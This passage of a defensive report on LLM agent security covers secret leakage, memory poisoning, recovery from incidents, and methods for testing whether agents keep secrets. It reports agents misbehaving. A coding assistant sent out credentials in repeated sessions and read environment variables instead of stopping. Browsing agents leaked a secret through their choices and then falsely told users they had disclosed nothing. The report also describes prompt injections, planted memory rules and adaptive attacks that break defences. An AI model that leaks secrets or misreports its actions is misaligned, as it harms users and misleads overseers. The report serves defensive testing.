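The evidence for the best pattern is weaker. GPT-4o leaked at most about 5 percent of items in any pattern, and the patterns ranked in a different order than they did for Llama. Ogundoyin and Ikram found hierarchies among the worst arrangements, but they counted data reaching any added agent, while MAMA placed one attacker at a chosen distance. MAMA also covers only a single run, not storage between sessions. Its result on distance still suggests a problem with shared memory, because even agents far apart in the message graph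 can easily get the secret from a store they can all read.

### Ten sessions with the same passwords

In November 2026, TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* described a leak that persisted without an attacker. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed code changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a service that stores code. The file also contained production passwords and credentials for a human resources system and a business intelligence service.

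The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it then found that a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, it read all the computer's environment variables instead of stopping. These are settings that programs use, often including passwords, and reading them exposed more credentials. The assistant recognised the mistake and advised replacing the credentials.

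The account comes from NordLayer, a security vendor whose monitoring product observed the session and which benefits from concern about such leaks. The article names neither the company nor the assistant, and does not report that anyone misused the credentials. But the events are plausible, since the project's instructions stayed the same and each new session followed them. Replacing the passwords alone wouldn't have been enough, because the eleventh session would have sent out the new ones.

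### Containing the damage and tracing it

If the company discovers the message to the false archive, its first task is to stop further leaks, even before anyone knows how the attack worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends revoking the agents' credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, switching off automatic forwarding and making shared storage read-only. The subagents' credentials also have to be revoked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a design in which revoking one credential revokes all those derived from it.

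The company should quarantine the hostile note and record what came from it before deleting anything. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends this order for suspect data because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence.

If the software has recorded what each step read and wrote, the company can trace the damage. Let W₀ be everything that the compromised part wrote. The search then repeats

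Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ ∪ {everything written by a step that read something in Wₖ}

until it finds nothing new. In the example, W₀ contains the web research agent's report from July. The July summary comes next, followed by the August checklist and then the October messages. The list will include some harmless items, because an agent may read a note without using it.

A second list should contain everything that the compromised part and the affected agents read, because any of them could have sent it out. The sales total is on this list even though the web research agent never had it. The company should treat each secret on it as exposed unless reliable records of outgoing traffic show otherwise.

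These records have to go back to July, so the company may need to keep them longer than its ordinary logs. They should identify messages and notes by random reference numbers and leave out the text, so that the secret isn't also stored in the records.

### Replacing credentials and repairing memory

The company can now replace every credential on the second list, but it first has to close the route that exposed them. In the coding assistant's case, this means changing the project's instructions, moving the GitLab token to a credential manager and removing the other passwords from the assistant's reach. The company should also check what anyone did with the old credentials during the three weeks, because replacing them doesn't undo earlier access.

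Memory needs a similar search for copies. Of the sessions that retrieved hostile text in the MemoryDojo tests, between 18 and 40 percent retrieved copies written after the original. With the rewritten passages, that share rose to between 37 and 63 percent. Deleting only the July summary would leave the August checklist in place.

Agents are unreliable at choosing which memories to delete. When Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, gave agents a general request to clean up their poisoned memories, the agents removed or neutralised the hostile content and kept all the required legitimate memories in only 56.1 percent of cases.

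Checking the provenance of stored entries works better than looking for suspicious wording. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test of seven repair methods on a store with 30 hostile entries. The score measured how well each method removed hostile entries, kept useful ones and prevented the hostile ones from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1, while detectors that examined the text scored 0.036. These detectors look for commands and leaked passwords, so they can miss a false rule about an audit archive, which looks like ordinary company information.

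Marking an entry as invalid may not be enough either. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems a cancelled policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both policies, one by default and the other only after a change to its settings, and each ranked the cancelled policy first. Agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. They saw the policies' text but not the mark. Software therefore has to check an entry's status and label whenever an agent reads memory, and withhold any entry that fails.

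The company can then rebuild the store from a backup made before July, add later entries that it cleared during the trace, and restart the agents with new credentials. Agents that still hold the false rule must not copy it back into the repaired store.

### Secrets that cannot be replaced

The company should tell the people affected what was exposed, when, and to whom, without waiting for the repair to finish, so that they have time to act. Their options depend on which secret was exposed.

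| Exposed secret | What makes the copy useless | What harm can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | Replacing it | Someone may already have used it to read or change data |
| Quarterly sales total | Publication | Someone may already have traded on it |
| Employee's medical record | Nothing | The employee may face harm for years |

If the sales total leaks, the finance director and the company's lawyers have to decide whether to publish it early. Publishing early would shorten the attacker's advantage from weeks to perhaps hours, but the company would have to finish checking its accounts sooner. If a medical record leaks, the company can only delete its own unnecessary copies, ask recipients to delete theirs and help the employee deal with the consequences. Agents should not keep facts like these in long-term memory when they can fetch them again from a protected database.

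## Testing whether the secrets stay in

A company that is about to launch an assistant, or has repaired one after a leak, needs evidence that the assistant will keep secrets. A reviewer can test this in a copy of the system that has the real agents, tools and policies but invented data, and that sends all outgoing traffic to test servers. Before the first run, the reviewer should write down each secret, who may receive it and what counts as a leak, because an awkward result is easy to explain away afterwards.

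### Marked secrets and working records

The search for copies described earlier used a single invented sales figure. An acceptance test needs several kinds of secret, such as a sales total, a password, a customer's name and a paragraph explaining a bad quarter, because agents handle them differently. Each run should use new values, so that if a figure from the third run turns up in the tenth, the reviewer knows it came through memory.

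The reviewer also has to check that the test itself works. El Yagoubi and colleagues use exact markers partly to confirm that their recording software works, and a reviewer can do the same by sending a marker through each channel. If a marker is missing from the records, the software isn't recording that channel.

The program that searches the records for leaks needs a similar check. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) tests leak detectors on secrets that are encoded, reversed, paraphrased, split into fragments or spread over several turns, and measures false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. Simple text matching can raise many false alarms. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes a search for short sequences of text shared by two model roles, which showed 84 percent leakage even though the software masked one role's private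 reasoning. Most of the overlap occurred because both roles were solving the same problem and used the same formulas and terms.

### Replacing each part with a stand-in

To find out what an attacker would gain from a compromised part, the reviewer replaces that part with a stand-in, a program that records everything it receives and may return anything. The stand-in gives normal answers in some runs and hostile ones in others. For the company assistant after the cuts described earlier, the plan could look like this:

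| Part replaced | Hostile behaviour to try | What it may obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Search tool | Returns pages with planted instructions | Competitors' names, quarter |
| Web research agent | Reports that it needs the company's own sales total | Competitors' names, quarter |
| Database agent | Queries other tables, puts instructions in its reply | Reference to the total |
| Orchestrator | Calls agents in a new order, asks for the total itself | Reference to the total |
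| Mail agent | Writes to a stranger, adds an image from an outside address | Text with a gap for the comparison |
| Mail server | Reports a failure and suggests another address | Total, in the comparison |
| Memory store | Returns a false rule about an extra recipient | Instructions for repeating the query |

After each run, the reviewer lists every secret that reached the stand-in or an address the attacker controls. Any secret not listed in the last column is a failure, even if the stand-in never passed it on. If several parts share a model or a supplier, the reviewer should also replace them all at the same time, because one attack may compromise them all.

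Replacing the mail agent with a script can test the enforcement code more thoroughly than prompt injection does, because a real model may ignore an injection and leave the code with nothing to block. The script can attempt every forbidden call directly, such as mailing the total to the bank, using one approval twice, or making two simultaneous calls that are harmful only in combination. The reference monitor should refuse all of them every time.

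Watching the real tool gives much less assurance than testing with the reviewer's stand-in. *PACE* (2026) points out that a tool's effect on an agent depends on the context of each call, so no audit of the tool can list all its possible effects. The supplier can also change the tool after the test. The stand-in shows what a malicious version would receive, although a cleverer attacker might make requests that the stand-in didn't.

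### Comparing runs that differ only in the secret

A stand-in finds secrets that arrive as text, but an outsider can also infer secrets from an agent's choices. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents for such leaks. In one task, the agent reads on one website that the user belongs to a trade union. It then registers the user for an event on another site, which offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one. The user has told the agent not to reveal personal details to any website, and neither site contains hostile text.

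The agent might pick the union's link for an unrelated reason, such as because it comes first. The team therefore tried every possible value of the secret, shuffled the links in each session, and ran sessions in which the agent had never seen the secret. They subtracted the rate at which those agents chose the matching link.

Agents that knew the secret chose the link that matched it in 61.1 percent of 7,630 sessions. They chose a given link in only 1.2 percent of sessions when the secret matched a different one. In 34.5 percent of the sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing, so a reviewer shouldn't rely on an agent's account of its own run.

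The reviewer applies the two-run noninterference test described earlier to the company assistant, with a sales total of 41.7 million euros in one run and 38.2 million in the other. The reviewer then compares everything each outsider can see in the two runs: search queries, page visits, recipients, message lengths, timing, errors and refusals.

Tests should also cover refusals, because a refusal can reveal a secret. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), an attacker asked models to repeat a list of short strings, the last of which was a fragment of a secret code. Some models repeated all but the last and explained that it overlapped with confidential information. A DeepSeek model refused without giving a reason when the list contained a fragment of the code, so an attacker could still test guesses by checking which ones the model refused.

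*AgentSecBench* (2026) defines a form of noninterference that permits certain intentional leaks. Suppose the company has agreed to tell the bank whether sales reached 40 million. The bank should then see no difference between a run with sales of 41.7 million and one with sales of 44.0 million. If the two runs have sales of 41.7 and 38.2 million, only the yes-or-no answer may differ.

### Allowing for chance

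Two runs of a language model can differ even when the secret is the same, so comparing one pair of runs with different secrets proves little. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) uses a randomisation test to compare agents with and without a defence. The same test works for comparing an agent's runs under two values of a secret.

Suppose the assistant searches for restructuring consultants in all six runs with low sales and in none of the six with high sales. If the secret had no effect on the searches, the labels "low" and "high" would be arbitrary. Only two of the 924 ways to assign six of each label to the 12 runs give a difference this large, so the probability of seeing one by chance is 0.2 percent. If the assistant searched in five low-sales runs and one high-sales run, 74 of the 924 assignments (8 percent) would give a difference at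 least as large, and the reviewer would need more runs to decide.

Rare differences take many more runs to find. If the search happens in 1 percent of low-sales runs and in no other runs, the reviewer needs about 300 low-sales runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A test that finds no clear difference does not prove that none exists, as Shahriar and colleagues also warn.

When a reviewer compares dozens of features, some will differ by chance, so any surprising difference should appear again in new runs. To catch features nobody thought to list, the reviewer can toss a coin before each run to choose between two sales figures, then have someone guess which was used from what the outsider can see. Random guessing would get 70 or more out of 100 right in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests.

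### When the test software decides the result

Details unrelated to security can change a test's outcome. Bounite and Iklassov ran agents on the ASB benchmark and changed only the programming language's random seed, which affected the order in which an agent saw its tools. Up to 17 percent of an agent's results changed, although the overall rate of successful attacks against it moved by at most 5 percentage points.

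Listing the tools in a fixed order can bias the results. With one Llama model, 193 of 400 attacks succeeded when the tools were in alphabetical order, and 118 when the order was reversed. The attackers' tools had names that began with capital letters, so ordinary sorting put them first, and some agents favour the first tool on a list. A reviewer should shuffle the tools in each run and record the order.

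Failed runs can also make a system look safe. When a server rejected every request, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks. Bounite and Iklassov count such runs as inconclusive. They also found that a warning in the prompt stopped many attacks on one agent, but in 69 percent of those cases the agent had called no tool. The reviewer has to report completed tasks alongside leaks, because an agent can avoid leaking secrets simply by not doing its work.

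The reviewer should also count approval requests separately. The reviewer can run the tests with a simulated user who approves every request, to find the leaks that only a careful person would stop. Runs with a user who refuses every request show how much work the system can do without approvals.

### Attackers who learn from the defence

Many of the tests described earlier used fixed attacks, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that human and automated attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to improve injections against ten defences. One of them, a classifier called PIGuard, had blocked all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the improved attacks succeeded 28.0 percent of the time. Some defences still helped, especially those that work outside the model.

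*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple design to test Progent. It compares the same tasks under three conditions:

- no defence, with standard attacks
- the defence, with standard attacks
- the defence, with attacks written to defeat it

The adaptive attacks target the language model that writes Progent's policies, because the rest of the defence is ordinary code. The reviewer of any system should likewise target the parts that depend on a model's judgement, such as a screener, a message checker or a model that approves releases.

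The attacker in the test should know what a determined outsider could learn. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives the attacking software a description of the defence and a summary of how the defence responds, including which tool calls it blocked, but no access to the model's internals. A report of the test should also state how many attempts the attacker had.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an adaptive attacker over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a filter in ordinary code, which checked each response before the user saw it, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for checks outside the model, but if a test detects leaks by the same rule as the filter, it will miss any encoded secret that the filter misses and still report zero leaks.

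### Removing a link between agents

When a test finds a leak, the reviewer needs to know which part of the system to fix. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing runs with and without the relevant link between agents. Suppose a planted web page makes the company assistant leak in 12 percent of runs, and the reviewer removes the web research agent's report to the orchestrator. The table shows three possible results, with invented rates.

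| Leaks with the link | Leaks without it | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12% | The leak does not depend on this link |
| 12% | 3% | The link makes the leak more likely |
| 12% | 0% | The leak needs this link |

Removing the report might prevent leaks only because the assistant can no longer do its job, so the reviewer should also try replacing it with a clean report in the same format. For a problem that exists only between agents, such as secret cooperation, Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the agents and varying how they are connected.

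Few published tests make such comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 tested attacks that could also work on a single agent, but only six included a single agent for comparison. An overlapping group of 36 works studied effects with no single-agent equivalent, but only 12 of these varied the relation they were studying. Studies without these comparisons may still show that an attack works, but not that the interaction between agents caused its success.

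The audit also found that 13 works calculated an attack success rate, but they did not agree on what to count. A 60 percent rate could refer to messages, agents or complete runs, so these figures are comparable only when their definitions match. Twenty works had full records of a run, but only one of these reported which events depended on which others. In 42 works, the group of agents was fixed from the start, so there is little evidence about systems that new agents can join.

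Researchers tested ten agents built on open models. They hid a secret string in tools such as a calendar and cloud storage, then tried 14 kinds of attack, including translated and encoded instructions. Every agent was vulnerable to at least one kind of attack. They also tested two Llama 3.1 models, first with no tools and the secret in the developer's instructions, then with the secret in a single tool.

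| Model | Leaks without tools | Leaks with one tool |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 22.4% | 63.0% |

Connecting a tool increased leaks in both models, but the secret's location and the attacks' wording also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Five defences, including markers around untrusted text and filters for suspicious input, reduced leaks by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7, but the larger Llama model still leaked in 24 percent of attacks. Without tools, neither model leaked in 100 harmless conversations, so a test of ordinary use would have missed the problem.

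### What zero leaks in 3,000 runs means

Suppose the reviewer sees no leaks in 3,000 independent runs. The leak rate may still be above zero, a point that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces to medical statistics. If each run leaks with probability p, the chance of n runs without a leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5 percent:

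(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 runs, the bound is 0.0998 percent, or about one leak in a thousand runs. If the company then uses the assistant 100 times a day for 30 days, and the leak rate is at this bound, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.000998)³⁰⁰⁰ = 95 percent.

This isn't a forecast, because the real rate could be much lower. It means that a system with a 95 percent chance of leaking in its first month would still have a 5 percent chance of passing the test. The two percentages mirror each other because the company plans as many runs as the reviewer tested. A longer test gives more assurance:

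| Test runs without a leak | Upper bound per run | Chance of a leak in 3,000 uses, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | 0.60% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95% |
| 15,000 | 0.020% | 45% |
| 175,000 | 0.0017% | 5% |

The bound also assumes that the detector finds every leak. If it finds only 80 percent of them, the bound for 3,000 runs rises to about 0.125 percent.

Repeating the same test provides less information than running the same number of independent tests. OMNI-LEAK, for instance, used only 20 injection texts in its 3,000 runs per model. If each text either always worked or always failed, 3,000 runs with no successful attack would be equivalent to 20 independent trials, and the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 14 percent.

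The reviewer also cannot test two barriers separately and multiply the results, because the barriers may fail together, as the holders of shares can. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that without assumptions about how failures depend on one another, testing the components of a system with several barriers gives no better bound than testing the whole system.

### When the attacker chooses the runs

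The calculation also assumes that the test runs represent future use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) can meet this assumption when it tests its bounds on unseen failures, because it draws 3,000 sessions at random from a known collection of 4,961. An attacker instead searches for a message that works and reuses it. If one message in a million always makes the assistant leak, a random test of 3,000 messages will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it will succeed every time she uses it.

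Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how much a limited search can miss. They planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. At least one prompt produced a leak in 30 combinations of secret and model. A random selection of 256 prompts would miss every leak in 41 percent of these combinations on average. If only one prompt leaks, the selection would miss it 94 percent of the time.

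More random runs help the reviewer estimate how often the assistant leaks secrets in ordinary work. The reviewer learns more about how it handles an attacker from adaptive attacks and from tests that replace a tool or subagent with a stand-in that behaves as if it were already compromised.

### Why a proof answers a different question

A proof about the enforcement code can cover every message an attacker might write. For example, it might show that the code never sends data labelled for the manager and director to anyone else, whatever a model produces. This is possible because the code is small and checks labels without predicting the model's behaviour. Feng and Stiller show that proving that no prompt causes a general model program to leak is a co-NP-complete problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method, although a single leaking run is easy to check.

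An attack success rate measures how often particular attacks worked against a complete system. It can reveal mistakes that the proof doesn't cover, such as a sales total without a label, a tool that bypasses the monitor, or a delay that shows whether sales were good. If someone forgot a label, a system with a valid proof can still leak in every run. But the rate covers only the attacks in the test, so a system that leaks can have a success rate of zero if nobody tried the right attack.

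The reviewer should ask exactly what a proof covers and then test its assumptions. For the label check, the reviewer should look for unlabelled secrets and ways to bypass the code, and use scripts to attempt forbidden calls.

### Evidence for accepting a system

The company should decide in advance how much risk it will accept for each secret, since a leaked password may matter more than a leaked meeting time. The reviewer can then work through this checklist:

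| Evidence | Reason to reject or restrict the system |
|---|---|
| A list of secrets, permitted recipients and holders | A test finds a holder or channel that is not on the list |
| Checks of the recording software and the leak detector | They miss a marker that the reviewer sent on purpose |
| Results with a stand-in for every part | A stand-in obtains a secret it may not have |
| Scripts that attempt forbidden calls | The enforcement code allows one |
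| Paired runs with different secrets | An outsider sees a difference beyond the permitted release |
| Several sessions with the same memory | Text planted in one session causes a leak in a later one |
| Adaptive attacks, with the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts | The attacker succeeds, or the tests used only a fixed list |
| The number of independent runs and leaks, with an upper bound | The bound is too high for the planned use |
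| Completed tasks, inconclusive runs and approval requests | The system is safe only because it does little work, or because a person catches its leaks |
| Any proof, with its assumptions | Nobody has tested the assumptions |
| A recovery exercise | The team cannot revoke every credential or trace a planted note |
| The versions of all models, prompts, tools and policies | The system in use differs from the one tested |
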